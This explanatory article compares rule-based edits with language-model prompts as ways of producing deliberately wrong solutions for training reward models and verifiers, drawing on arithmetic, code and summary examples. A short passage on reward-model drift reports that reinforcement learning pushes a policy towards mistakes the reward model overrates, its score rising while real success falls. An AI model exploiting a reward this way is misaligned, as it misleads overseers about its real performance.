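# Prompting language models to write subtle mistakes versus rule-based corruption

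## Why reward models are trained on deliberately wrong solutions

One way to make training data for reward models, which grade the work of language models, is to take a solution known to be correct and deliberately add a mistake. Developers then train the reward model to prefer the original to the corrupted copy. The mistake can come from a hand-coded edit, such as a changed digit, or from a language model prompted to write something plausible but wrong. The two methods differ in cost and in the mistakes they produce, and it is not obvious that either produces the mistakes the reward model will later have to catch.

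### Policies, reward models and verifiers

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a problem x and a solution y and returns one number, the solution's score. The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training strengthens whatever received a high reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys how developers use a reward model's scores: to pick the best of several answers while a model is in use, to filter model-written data for later training, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A wrong solution with a high score does harm in all of these cases, because either a user receives it or the policy learns from it.

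A verifier judges only whether a solution, or a step of it, is correct, whereas a reward model's score may also reflect tone, length or anything else that people prefer. The literature uses the two terms loosely, and Liu and colleagues treat them as near synonyms, but the distinction is worth keeping.

A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. Training labels for an outcome reward model usually come from comparing the final answer with an answer key. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. When used to select from many sampled solutions per problem, their process reward model picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of the test problems, clearly beating the outcome reward model.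 The two large models were trained on different data, but the process reward model also did better in a smaller comparison on identical data. Training the large process reward model took about 800,000 step labels from human labellers.

Most reward models learn from pairs, each with a better and a worse solution to the same problem. Where the better one is correct and the worse one is not, the loss on a single pair (the quantity that training makes small) is

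loss = −log σ( r(correct) − r(wrong) ),  with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct solution is better than the wrong one. That probability is the sigmoid function σ applied to the correct solution's score minus the wrong one's. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which every item has a hidden strength p and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns that fraction into σ(r_i − r_j). The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

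The loss is 0.69 when the two solutions score equally. It falls to 0.31 when the correct solution scores 1 point higher and to 0.007 when it scores 5 points higher, and it rises to 1.31 when the wrong solution scores 1 point higher. The gradient that pushes the scores apart has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and below 0.01 at a gap of 5. Pairs with an obviously wrong solution therefore soon add almost nothing to training, while hard negatives, which are wrong solutions that are difficult to tell from correct ones, remain useful.

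Lightman and colleagues showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current process reward model rated highly although the final answer was wrong. In a smaller simulation, with a large reward model standing in for the labellers, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on solutions drawn at random.

A process reward model usually has a simpler loss, the negative log of the probability it assigns to each step's true label. But it needs more information from the data, because a person or program has to identify which step is wrong.

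### How a reward model goes out of date

The solutions used to train a reward model can become outdated because the policy changes after they are collected. In the standard recipe, developers sample pairs of answers from an early version of the policy, ask people which answer is better, fit a reward model to their choices, and use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards higher scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the reward model with the lowest expected loss on the early policy's outputs generally has a higher loss on the current policy's outputs than the best reward model for those outputs, and never a lower one. More data from the early policy does not close the gap. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly,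 so the parameters that fit one policy's outputs best generally fit another's less well than other parameters would.

Their remedy gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter policy, this raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a larger reward model used in place of human judges. The experiments cover summaries and chat, so the mechanism carries over to verifiers of mathematics more than the size of the gain does.

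Drift under reinforcement learning is also worse than an accidental change of style, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including mistakes that the reward model wrongly rates highly. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting reward model as least well calibrated in the regions that optimisation visits most. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the score from a process reward model kept rising during training while the policy's real success rate peaked and then fell. The paper names too little training data as another possible cause, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall is due to drift.

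Better policies also make less visible mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used fifteen language models both to write solutions and to check them. When the writer was stronger, the checkers rejected wrong solutions much less often but accepted right ones only slightly more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a case in which the share of wrong solutions that a checker rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the writer improved. These comparisons are between different models rather than stages of one policy's training, but they suggest that errors from an older, weaker policy give a reward model easy practice.

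Fresh labels would help, but human labeling is slow and expensive, and a reward model that learns from a stronger judge model inherits that judge's limits. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by having the reward model label the policy's new answers itself, based on whether each answer's score is above or below the model's own estimate of the average for that prompt. Average accuracy over six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3. The gain is modest, and the method has no outside check on the reward model's confident mistakes.

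### Where wrong solutions come from

Planting a mistake in a correct solution avoids the cost of human labelling. The developer knows that the original was right, so the edited copy should be wrong, and the error should be in the edited line. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) say they can easily confirm that an injected step in their arithmetic data is wrong because they have the correct step it replaced. *FG-PRM* (2024), which trains a process reward model on planted mistakes, gives the cost of human step-by-step annotation as its motive.

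Rule-based corruption plants the error with a hand-coded edit. Wu and colleagues, for example, drop or add a carry in an addition, or replace a digit. Prompted corruption hands the job to a language model. The prompt in *VersaPRM* (2025) requests an incorrect step that matches the style of the earlier steps and seems believable, together with an explanation of the flaw. The border between the two is not sharp. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), a language model edits its own correct solutions, but under instructions to replace, swap or delete a few symbols, which is close to what a rule would do. (That work uses its pairs to train the policy directly and not to train a reward model, though the pairs have the same form.)

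The remaining source is the policy's own failures. A mistake that a model makes when asked for a correct solution is a natural error, and it is on-policy if that model is the policy. Developers collect these errors by sampling many solutions to a problem and keeping those whose final answer doesn't match the answer key. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) gathered wrong solutions this way in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, again to improve a policy. On-policy errors are the standard for judging planted ones because the mistakes a reward model has to detect in use are the policy's own.

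One reason to introduce errors deliberately is that a wrong final answer doesn't show where the solution went wrong. Setlur and colleagues point out that many steps in such a solution can be correct, and that a solution can also reach the right answer despite bad steps. One method they study looks for the step after which the policy's continuations can no longer be expected to reach the right answer. This requires a good deal of extra sampling, and the step it finds depends on the policy and may not be the first faulty inference.

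The answer check can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that labeled a model's answers as wrong when they failed the check, but 16.4% of them turned out to be correct because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison missed an equivalent form. Finally, the method needs an answer key and a policy that sometimes fails. If the policy always solves a problem, it produces no natural errors for that problem, though a rule or a prompt can still introduce one into the solution.

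### One problem and four criteria

A shop sells 12 boxes of 15 pens, and customers return 20% of the pens. How many pens do they keep? The table shows a correct solution and three attempts to corrupt it.

| Version | Working | Answer | True status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 × 15 = 180; 20% of 180 = 36; 180 − 36 = 144 | 144 | correct |
| Rule changes 180 to 190 in the first line | 12 × 15 = 190; 20% of 180 = 36; 180 − 36 = 144 | 144 | wrong first line, right answer |
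| Prompted model takes 20% off the boxes | 12 − 2.4 = 9.6, so about 10 boxes; 10 × 15 = 150 | 150 | wrong |
| Prompted model rewrites the last two lines | 12 × 15 = 180; 0.8 × 180 = 144 | 144 | correct, but labelled wrong |

Realism is the degree to which a corrupted solution reads like an honest attempt. The rule-based version does poorly because its first line gives 190 but its second line still uses 180. A verifier could learn to catch such solutions by noticing that the numbers don't match, without checking any multiplication. The solution that reaches 150 has consistent working, and its rounding is plausible because shops do not usually sell six tenths of a box. Surface traces also make a corrupted solution less realistic. These are features unrelated to correctness, such as length or tone, that reveal the solution was edited.

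Control is how exactly the developer can choose the type, place, size and number of the mistakes. A rule lets the developer choose all of these, for example by changing a particular digit on a particular line to make the number ten too high, in as many solutions as they like. A prompted model may not follow its instructions, and even when it makes a mistake as asked, it may misidentify which step is wrong. In the solution that gives 150, the error is rounding 9.6 to 10. Taking 20% off the boxes is valid, because 9.6 × 15 gives the correct answer of 144, but a hasty reader would blame that step. If the prompted model labels it as the planted mistake, a process reward model trained on that label will learn to reject a valid step.

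Label noise is the share of training labels that are false. The last row of the table is an accidentally correct corruption, an edited solution that is labeled "wrong" but is still correct. Even a few of these can matter because of how the pairwise loss works. A good reward model would give both correct solutions about the same score, but at a score gap of zero, the loss gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.5, far larger than for pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. As training goes well, bad labels therefore account for a growing share of the remaining gradient. Developers can check corrupted solutions and discard those that fail, and the yield is the share of attempts that pass.

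The rule's version is more awkward to use. The label on its first line is accurate, so it is clean data for a process reward model. But its final answer, 144, is correct, so labeling the whole solution wrong adds noise to the training data of an outcome reward model that relies only on final answers.

A single solution can be realistic on its own, but likeness to the policy's errors depends on the whole collection of mistakes. Suppose the policy, when it fails on the pens problem, nearly always answers 36 because it stops at the number of pens returned. The answer of 150 would then be realistic but of little use. A mistake that looks unrealistic can also resemble the policy's errors. A small model that multiplies badly may well write 12 × 15 = 190 by mistake, although it would probably carry the 190 forward and finish at 152.

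Coverage partly measures how closely planted errors resemble a policy's natural ones. It is the share of the natural errors that a corruption method produces at least once in a given number of samples. It ignores how often each error occurs and in what context, and even high coverage may not be enough. Wu and colleagues covered more than 95% of natural errors in multiplication, but the small models they trained still handled natural errors much worse than planted ones. Those models were trained to correct their own mistakes, not to score others' work.

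## Corrupting a solution by rule

A corruption rule is a short program that takes a correct solution and returns a wrong one. The steps are much the same for arithmetic, code and prose. The program scans the solution for places where its edit is possible, such as every sum or every personal name. It discards places that fail its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold for the edit to make sense, and applies the edit at one of the remaining places. It then either redoes the later steps that depended on the changed value or leaves them as they were. Finally, it stores the type and position of the error as the training label.

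Corrupting a solution by rule is easiest when a program also wrote the problem. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated school-style word problems from a graph that records which quantities depend on which others. In one problem, the number of film studios at a school is the sum of two other quantities. A solution that starts to calculate the number of studios before it has both quantities is wrong, and a program can detect this from the graph alone. At the start of each sentence in a correct solution, their program inserts a quantity that can't be calculated yet with probability p, followed by a marker that retracts it. After each insertion, it inserts another with the same probability, so the expected number of errors per sentence is p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.5. They tried values of p from 0.01 to 0.5. They chose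 not to have GPT-4 write the errors because they had no evidence that it could do so reliably. They used the data to train policies that correct themselves, but the labels would work equally well for training a verifier.

### The Berkeley multiplication injector

Most solutions don't come with a dependency graph, but arithmetic has enough structure for simpler rules. Wu and colleagues, at Berkeley, built an error injector for solutions that multiply one four-digit number by another, one digit at a time, and add up the results. Each of its six operators changes the result of a single step. The table shows each operator applied to the step 9872 + 86380 = 96252 and the probability that the program picks it. The carry error is Wu and colleagues' own example, and the other wrong results only illustrate the definitions.

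| Operator | Change to the result | Example | Addition steps | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry error | adds or drops a carry in a column that sums to 9 or 10 | 106252 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Small offset | adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 | 96259 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Larger offset | adds a random whole number from −100 to 100 | 96190 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| One digit | replaces a random digit with a different one | 91252 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
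| One nearby digit | replaces a random digit with a different one at most 2 away | 96452 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Two digits | replaces two neighbouring digits with random ones | 96732 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the carry example, the leftmost column holds an 8 and a carried 1. The program treats their sum as 10 instead of 9, so it writes 0 and carries another 1, which makes the result ten thousand too high. This operator can't edit an addition in which no column sums to 9 or 10. It is the only one of the six operators that imitates a cause of error, since the other five just change the digits of the result. On addition steps, the program introduces a carry error half the time and otherwise draws from the other five, so each of those is half as likely as it is on other steps. Some draws change nothing (an offset can be zero), but they can be detected by comparing the output with the original step.

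Wu and colleagues found the operators by training two small models, Qwen2.5 and gemma2-2b-it, on correct solutions and reading through the mistakes the models then made. They set the probabilities by hill climbing, changing the settings a little at a time and keeping the changes that improved the final accuracy of gemma2-2b-it, a model they left out of the main experiments. The 0.50 for carry errors is therefore a setting that helped one small policy learn to multiply, not a measure of how often models make carry errors. A developer training a reward model would have to tune against something else, such as how well the reward model ranks the policy's real solutions. The tuning also didn't prevent the poor results on natural errors mentioned earlier.

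The injector put between one and four errors into a fifth of the training solutions, at steps chosen uniformly at random. More elaborate ways of choosing the steps brought no improvement. The choice of operators mattered more in a second task, four-by-four Sudoku. Half of the planted moves were invalid, such as ones that repeated a number in a row, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one candidate. When Wu and colleagues planted only invalid moves, the models did not learn to correct errors at all.

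In this data, the wrong step never affects the rest of the solution because an admission of the mistake and the correct step immediately follow it. A wrong solution for a reward model doesn't include this correction, so the developer has to decide how the solution should continue after the error.

### Redoing the steps after the error

The pens problem shows the choice. The rule again changes 180 to 190 in the first line.

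| Line | Original | Edited only | Edited and recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 180 | 12 × 15 = 190 | 12 × 15 = 190 |
| 2 | 20% of 180 = 36 | 20% of 180 = 36 | 20% of 190 = 38 |
| 3 | 180 − 36 = 144 | 180 − 36 = 144 | 190 − 38 = 152 |

If the steps after the error are not recomputed, a verifier can reject the solution just by noticing the mismatch between 190 and 180. If most of the wrong solutions in training have this flaw, the verifier may learn only to spot such mismatches, and would then accept a solution in which a policy gets 190 and carries it forward. When the later steps are recomputed, the only false statement is 12 × 15 = 190, so the verifier has to check the multiplication.

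To recompute the later steps, a program needs a record of how each number was derived. Replacing every 180 with 190 would update the copied totals but not the 36 calculated from them, and it would introduce an unintended error if 180 also appeared for another reason, such as a price. It is safer to store the solution as a small calculation (total = 12 × 15, returned = 0.2 × total, kept = total − returned), overwrite the total and rerun the remaining steps. Even then, if the rule changed 180 to 187, the shop would get back 37.4 pens and its customers would keep 149.6, which is clearly wrong without checking the arithmetic. The rule must therefore also require the new total to be divisible by five. Editing only the last line would avoid these problems because no later steps depend on it, but every error would then be at the end and could be identified by its position.

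For logical deductions, a symbolic prover, which is a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given facts, can recompute the steps after an error. Chi and Wang (2026) use one at every stage in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. To put an error at step k of a correct chain s₁ to s_T, they keep the steps before k, replace step k with a conclusion that does not follow from them, and recompute the later steps as though that conclusion were true. The kind of error depends on the logical rule at step k. For example, if exactly one of A and B is true, and A is false, the correct conclusion is that B is true. The planted conclusion can be that B is false, as if A and B always had the same truth value. If the prover finds that the planted conclusion does follow from the earlier steps, the program discards the example. Finally, a prompted language model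 puts both chains into English with the same names and background, so that they differ mainly in their reasoning.

Some of the errors Chi and Wang plant need another kind of check because the planted conclusion may be true. One of their chains applies a rule before establishing a fact that the rule requires, yet still reaches the right final conclusion. The step label is accurate, but labelling the whole chain by its conclusion would mark it correct. Chi and Wang also count needlessly repeating an earlier step as an error. Developers who want a verifier to judge only correctness should leave this type of error out.

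The correct labels for later steps depend on whether the program recomputed them. Chi and Wang mark the first wrong step and everything after it as invalid, which is reasonable when all the later steps build on the error. If the program hadn't recomputed the later steps in the pens solution, the same convention would train a process reward model to reject "20% of 180 = 36", which is true and uses the right total.

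Chi and Wang trained process reward models on 20,000 of these examples and used them to pick one of eight sampled answers on seven logic benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.591, compared with 0.528 when the untrained model picked the answer and 0.574 when the most common answer was used. The training transferred weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. Chi and Wang compared their models with the untrained model and with models trained on other process data, but not with models trained on the same chains without recomputation, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from recomputing.

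### Edits to a program's syntax tree

Code needs no separate recomputation, because running the edited program carries the error through to its output. The difficulty is keeping the program valid after the edit. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system from Baidu's Qianfan team that produces bug-fixing tasks for coding agents, makes such edits in what it calls its procedural mode. A parser first turns the source file into a syntax tree, in which every loop, condition and arithmetic expression is a node with a known position in the file. Queries on the tree find the nodes that a given operator could change. SWE-Hub then checks the operator's preconditions, for instance that a function contains a loop before it tries to break one, and replaces only the chosen node's bytes. The queries for each programming language are in a configuration file, so adding a language does not require rewriting the operators.

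There are thirteen corruption operators. Those that act on expressions replace an operator in the code with a related one (+ with −), invert a comparison (> becomes ≤), swap the two sides of a − b, reduce a + b to a, or change an integer constant by one. Others swap the two branches of a condition or shuffle the statements in a function. Others delete a loop, condition or assignment, or remove error handling, either with the code it protects or while leaving that code in place. The rest change classes by dropping a parent class, deleting a method or reordering the members.

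Many of these edits could be harmless, so SWE-Hub runs the project's tests and keeps an edit only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. Making an edit takes almost no compute, but according to *SWE-Hub*, running the tests takes the largest share of compute in such pipelines.

The Qianfan team acknowledges that a flipped comparison can pass the test check and still be trivial to find, and that edits inside one function tend to cause failures close by, whereas real faults often surface in a different part of the program. Their system therefore has language models write some of its bugs, as does SWE-smith, the earlier system it builds on. The tasks are for agents that repair code, so they give no direct evidence about reward models. The operators would work unchanged for making pairs of correct and incorrect programs, but the easily found bugs would be easy negatives.

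### Swapped names and numbers in summaries

Rules for corrupting prose have been in use for longer, mostly in research on whether machine-written summaries agree with their sources. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a verifier, FactCC, almost entirely on rule-made errors. They found that most errors in the output of the summarisation systems of the time involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, and wrote a rule for each. Their program takes a sentence from a news article, uses a tagger to find names and numbers, and replaces one with another from the same article. It swaps pronouns within the same grammatical group, such as one possessive for another, and negates sentences by adding or removing "not" after an auxiliary verb. It also records the location of each edit, which was used to train a second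 version of the verifier to locate the error.

How natural the corrupted text looked depended on which swaps the rules allowed. Kryściński and colleagues kept numbers apart from names but put people, places and institutions in a single group, and one of their examples turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The later *GO FIGURE* (2020) and *CLIFF* (2021) swap an entity only for another of the same type. *GO FIGURE* draws replacements from the whole collection of articles, so it can also insert names that the source never mentions. One *CLIFF* example moves an owl from Flintshire to Bettisfield, an error that a reader can't detect without the article.

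FactCC did well for its time. On 503 sentences from real summarisation systems, it reached a class-balanced accuracy of 74%, while the same kind of model trained on large human-labelled datasets for related tasks scored about 52%, barely better than guessing. Kryściński and colleagues justified their rules by noting that summarisers mostly paraphrased single source sentences, and a system that does little more than copy tends to get details wrong.

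Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, examined errors by a newer model trained to compress a BBC article into one sentence, and found that 60% of them introduced material absent from the source. In a second collection, of longer news summaries, most errors misdescribed events because the model had shortened or merged sentences. The rule-made data matched neither pattern. Where it contained errors about events, almost all came from pronoun swaps. Verifiers trained on it did poorly on the real errors, and those trained on human marking of the exact wrong words did better. Similarly, in an earlier experiment in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), a model trained on rule-made word swaps did well on new swaps but not on test data made by other methods. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive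 Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, calls rule-based construction a performance bottleneck because nobody can simulate every type of error.

Researchers increasingly use models to generate the errors. Goyal and Durrett tested data made by taking a paraphrasing model's tenth-best rewording, which is more likely than its best to contain a mistake. *CLIFF* blanks out part of a correct summary for a language model to refill, and also uses whole summaries written by a summarisation system. In one refilled summary, an owl turns up "dead in London".

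By 2023 the old swaps were too easy to serve as a test. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) tested three specialised detectors on 150 hand-selected FactCC examples, and two of them reached balanced accuracies of 97% and 94%. They suspected that the detectors had overfitted to a simple task. In place of the swaps, they built a new benchmark by having people verify a small set of summaries and then judge many edited versions of each. GPT-4 was the best model they tested, and it scored 8% below their estimate of human performance.

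### Cost, control and reach

Rules remain attractive because a program can make a million edits for almost nothing, record exactly where each one is, and produce each type as often as the developer likes. Each advantage has conditions, however, and the labels are exact only if the rule's preconditions are. Ye and colleagues found this when they tried a simpler rule that needs no dependency graph. It takes a quantity from a later sentence of the solution and inserts it early as a mistake, but sometimes the solver could already have worked that quantity out, so the step is not wrong. At an error rate of 0.1, policies learning to correct themselves from this data averaged 95.5% across the test sets, as good as with genuine errors (94.9%) and better than with error-free solutions (91.8%). At a rate of 0.5, the average fell to 74.6%, compared with 97.5% for genuine errors.

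Developers also have limited control over how often each type of error appears, because a corruption rule applies only where a solution contains something it can change. In Chi and Wang's training set, 36% of the errors mishandle "exactly one of the two", even after they rebalanced the types. They explain that such errors arise naturally from their templates for logical rules, so a developer can't infer from this how often a policy makes them. A proof written in ordinary sentences may contain no number, operator or name worth changing.

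The more serious limit is that a rule produces only errors that somebody thought of and could express as an edit. Chi and Wang acknowledge this about their templates, and add that their method suits subjects with a fairly explicit logical form. In the pens problem, a rule that deletes the last line leaves 36 as the answer, which reproduces the mistake of stopping too early. But no change to a digit or operator produces a solution that takes the 20% off the boxes and rounds to ten. That mistake starts from a different idea of what to calculate, and every later line has to follow that idea. A programmer could hand-code it for problems about packed goods, but would have to start again for the next kind of problem. Simple edits also can't produce a solution that applies Pythagoras' theorem to a triangle without a right angle, since the new lines have to make the theorem look applicable. Wu and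 colleagues, who chose rules for multiplication, acknowledge that a language model may be the only scalable way to imitate errors in more complicated reasoning.

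## Prompting a model to write the mistake

In a corruption prompt, a developer gives a language model all or part of a correct solution and asks for a wrong version. The request can be as general as "introduce an error", or it can specify the kind of mistake, how much text may change and what should happen afterwards. Because the model can read the solution, the developer can ask for a misunderstanding without coding it for each new kind of problem. However, the developer loses the certainty of a rule, because the model chooses the actual edit and may not follow the prompt.

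### The parts of a corruption prompt

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) needed both right and wrong solutions to test existing process reward models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, then corrupted half of the solutions. The corruption prompt has all the usual parts. It gives the model a solution and asks it to change exactly one step near the middle by adding a subtle logical error, an arithmetic slip or a flipped sign. The later steps must follow from the changed one and lead to a wrong final answer, and the style, formatting and tone must not change.

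If the prompt asks for a single changed step, there is only one place to label, and a program can find it by comparing the two versions. Changing a step near the middle leaves later steps for the error to spread to. This placement would be risky in training data, because a verifier could learn to expect errors in the middle, but Shihab and colleagues only test models.

Requiring later steps to follow from the mistake serves the same purpose as a stored calculation in rule-based corruption. Requiring a wrong final answer excludes corruptions such as the earlier 12 × 15 = 190, after which the solution still ended at the correct 144. It also lets a program check the result against the answer key. The style instruction is meant to prevent surface traces.

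The prompt leaves the choice among the three kinds of error to the writer, so nothing in it guarantees a balanced mix.

Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 of the corrupted solutions by hand and judged that 98% kept the style and formatting of the original. Every validated solution reached a wrong answer because of the planted error, but the researchers had already excluded invalid and ambiguous attempts, so this result doesn't show how often an attempt succeeds.

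The five process reward models had only moderate success on the finished collection. The correlation between a solution's score and its correctness ranged from 0.10 to 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations don't show that the planted errors were especially hard to spot, because the uncorrupted half could also contain natural errors and each solution's score was the average over its steps. If a model scores one wrong step at 0 and nine consistent-looking steps at 1, the solution still gets 0.9.

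The main experiment gives a better reason to take the style instruction seriously. Shihab and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing their correctness, for example by inserting sentences that restate earlier results. This padding raised the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used model, by more than a tenth for 47.6% of the solutions. Reordering independent steps cut the correlation for another model, Math-Shepherd, from 0.38 to about 0.23. Process reward models evidently respond to the number and order of steps, so if a writer adds or moves steps while planting an error, the score may change for reasons other than the error.

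### From a few changed tokens to a new answer

Other designs differ in how much of the solution the writer may change, and *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* allows the least. The policy first samples five solutions to a problem, and a program picks one that reaches the right answer. The policy then edits that solution one step at a time. For each step, the prompt contains the problem, the previous steps, the step to edit and one instruction drawn at random from a set covering five types of error: a wrong calculation, a wrong substitution, a missing term, terms in the wrong order and a wrong symbol. For a missing term, for example, the instruction is to delete a term so that the calculation becomes wrong.

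An edit typically changes about ten tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A program then counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other (the edit distance) and discards pairs that differ too much. Nothing checks that the edited step is wrong. The argument for skipping this check is that almost any edit to a number or symbol makes the mathematics wrong. That is mostly true of changes to digits, but reordering terms can leave a step correct, since 12 × 15 and 15 × 12 both equal 180.

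The system in *FG-PRM* is more selective about where an error can go, and it uses six types of error. Three contradict the facts in the question, an earlier step or the user's instructions. The other three are calculation errors, false statements about the real world and invented facts that nobody could verify.

Before inserting an error, a language model reads the solution up to a given step and decides whether that step contains what the error type needs. It must explain its decision and then answer yes or no. For example, the step 12 × 15 = 180 contains a calculation and two numbers from the question, so the model could change the result or miscopy one of the numbers. It could not insert an error about a real-world fact, because the step doesn't contain one. This check has the same purpose as a rule's preconditions but relies on a model's judgement.

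If the answer is yes, a second prompt contains the problem and the correct steps so far, and instructs the writer, Llama-3-70B, to produce a next step with the chosen type of error. The prompt defines the type, lists ways of producing it and requires the new step to fit its context. It includes two worked examples, each with an explanation of the flaw. The writer composes a new step here, whereas in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* it changes an existing one.

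*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lets the model revise the whole answer. The prompt contains the question, the original answer, and the name and description of one of three error types: incorrect facts or calculations, faulty logic, or invented material. The model must return only the revised answer. The method covers general questions as well as mathematics. GPT-4o wrote the prompt template.

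Two larger models then judged whether each answer contained the named error, replying only yes or no. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, found logic errors in 11,249 of the rejected answers in the original dataset and in 45,815 of the rewritten ones. If these counts are out of the dataset's roughly 64,000 questions, the judge found no logic error in more than a quarter of the rewritten answers that were supposed to have one. Rao and colleagues use the counts as evidence that the injection works, but don't describe using the judgments to remove answers where it failed.

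*LLMorpheus* (2024) masks one fragment of a program and asks a language model for a replacement. The mask determines where the edit goes and how much code it replaces, much as a rule would, and the model writes the new code.

The table applies each design to the pens problem. The results in the last column are made-up illustrations of what a writer might return.

| Design | What the writer sees | What it returns | Possible result |
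|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | the whole solution | the solution with one step changed and later steps adjusted | 12 × 15 = 180; 20% of 180 = 38; 180 − 38 = 142 |
| *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* | the problem, the earlier steps and one correct step | the same step with a few tokens changed | 20% of 180 = 46 |
| *FG-PRM* | the problem and the correct steps so far | a new step with a given type of error | customers return 25%, so 0.25 × 180 = 45 |
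| Rao and colleagues | the problem, the whole answer and an error type | a revised answer | 20% of 180 = 36, so they keep 36 |
| *LLMorpheus* | a program with one fragment masked | a replacement fragment | percent(20, pens) becomes percent(20, boxes) |

### What training on prompted errors achieved

The results from *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, published in 2024, concern a policy and not a reward model. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the pairwise loss given earlier, but with a different score:

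score(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy being trained writes solution y to problem x, π₀ is the same policy before training, and β is a constant. A solution therefore scores highly if training has made it more likely.

This method has a problem with nearly identical pairs. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall even while both solutions become less likely. When two steps share almost all their tokens, lowering the probability of the wrong one tends to lower the probability of the right one too. The remedy was an extra term that raises the probability of the correct solution whenever it drops below its starting value. A reward model doesn't have this problem because it doesn't write solutions.

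The useful comparison is between planted errors and the policy's own errors. For each problem, training could use a wrong solution from the policy's attempts to solve it, a planted error, or both. The table gives accuracy on MATH, in per cent.

| Policy | Before training | Sampled errors only | Planted errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.3 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
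| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 53.6 | 54.2 | – | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.4 | 75.0 | – | 75.1 |

For the first two policies, planted errors worked about as well as natural ones. Either source alone gave most of the improvement, and combining them worked slightly better. With 5,000 test problems, the sampling error on each accuracy is roughly 0.7 points, so the extra 1.7 points for Qwen2-7B is encouraging but not decisive. For Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of the four before training, adding planted errors changed accuracy by only 0.06 points before rounding. The policies are all from 2024, and these results give little reason to expect a large gain for much better ones.

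The kind of error probably limits the gain as well. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, a 72-billion-parameter model solved 4 of 30 problems both before and after training. The paper's explanation is that failures on such problems don't come from subtle slips. GPT-4o classified the first error in each of Qwen2-7B's wrong MATH solutions and put about three quarters of them into the five types. A manual check of 50 classifications found 46 accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B, calculation errors were still the largest group, but 29% of the errors fell outside all five types.

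*FG-PRM*, also from 2024, tests verifiers directly, so its results carry over more easily to reward models. It expanded 700 training solutions with human step labels into 12,000 with planted errors, separately for MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Six process reward models each learned to detect one type of error. At test time, they used their combined score to pick one of 64 solutions written by Llama-3-70B.

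With verifiers based on Llama-3-8B, the accuracy of the selected solutions on MATH was:

| How the solution was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 48% |
| Verifier trained on human step labels | 53% |
| Verifier trained on a 12,000-example sample of Math-Shepherd | 53% |
| One verifier trained on planted errors, labelled only right or wrong | 54% |
| Six verifiers trained on planted errors, one for each type | 58% |

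(Math-Shepherd is also the name of a dataset whose step labels come from automatic sampling.) Training on the planted data alone scored one point higher than training on a much smaller set of human labels, and the larger gain came with the six specialised verifiers. It's not clear that knowing the error types caused that larger gain. A single verifier trained to name the type reached only 54%, which the paper attributes to each type being rare in its training data. Six models also have six times the capacity of one, and combining models often helps in itself.

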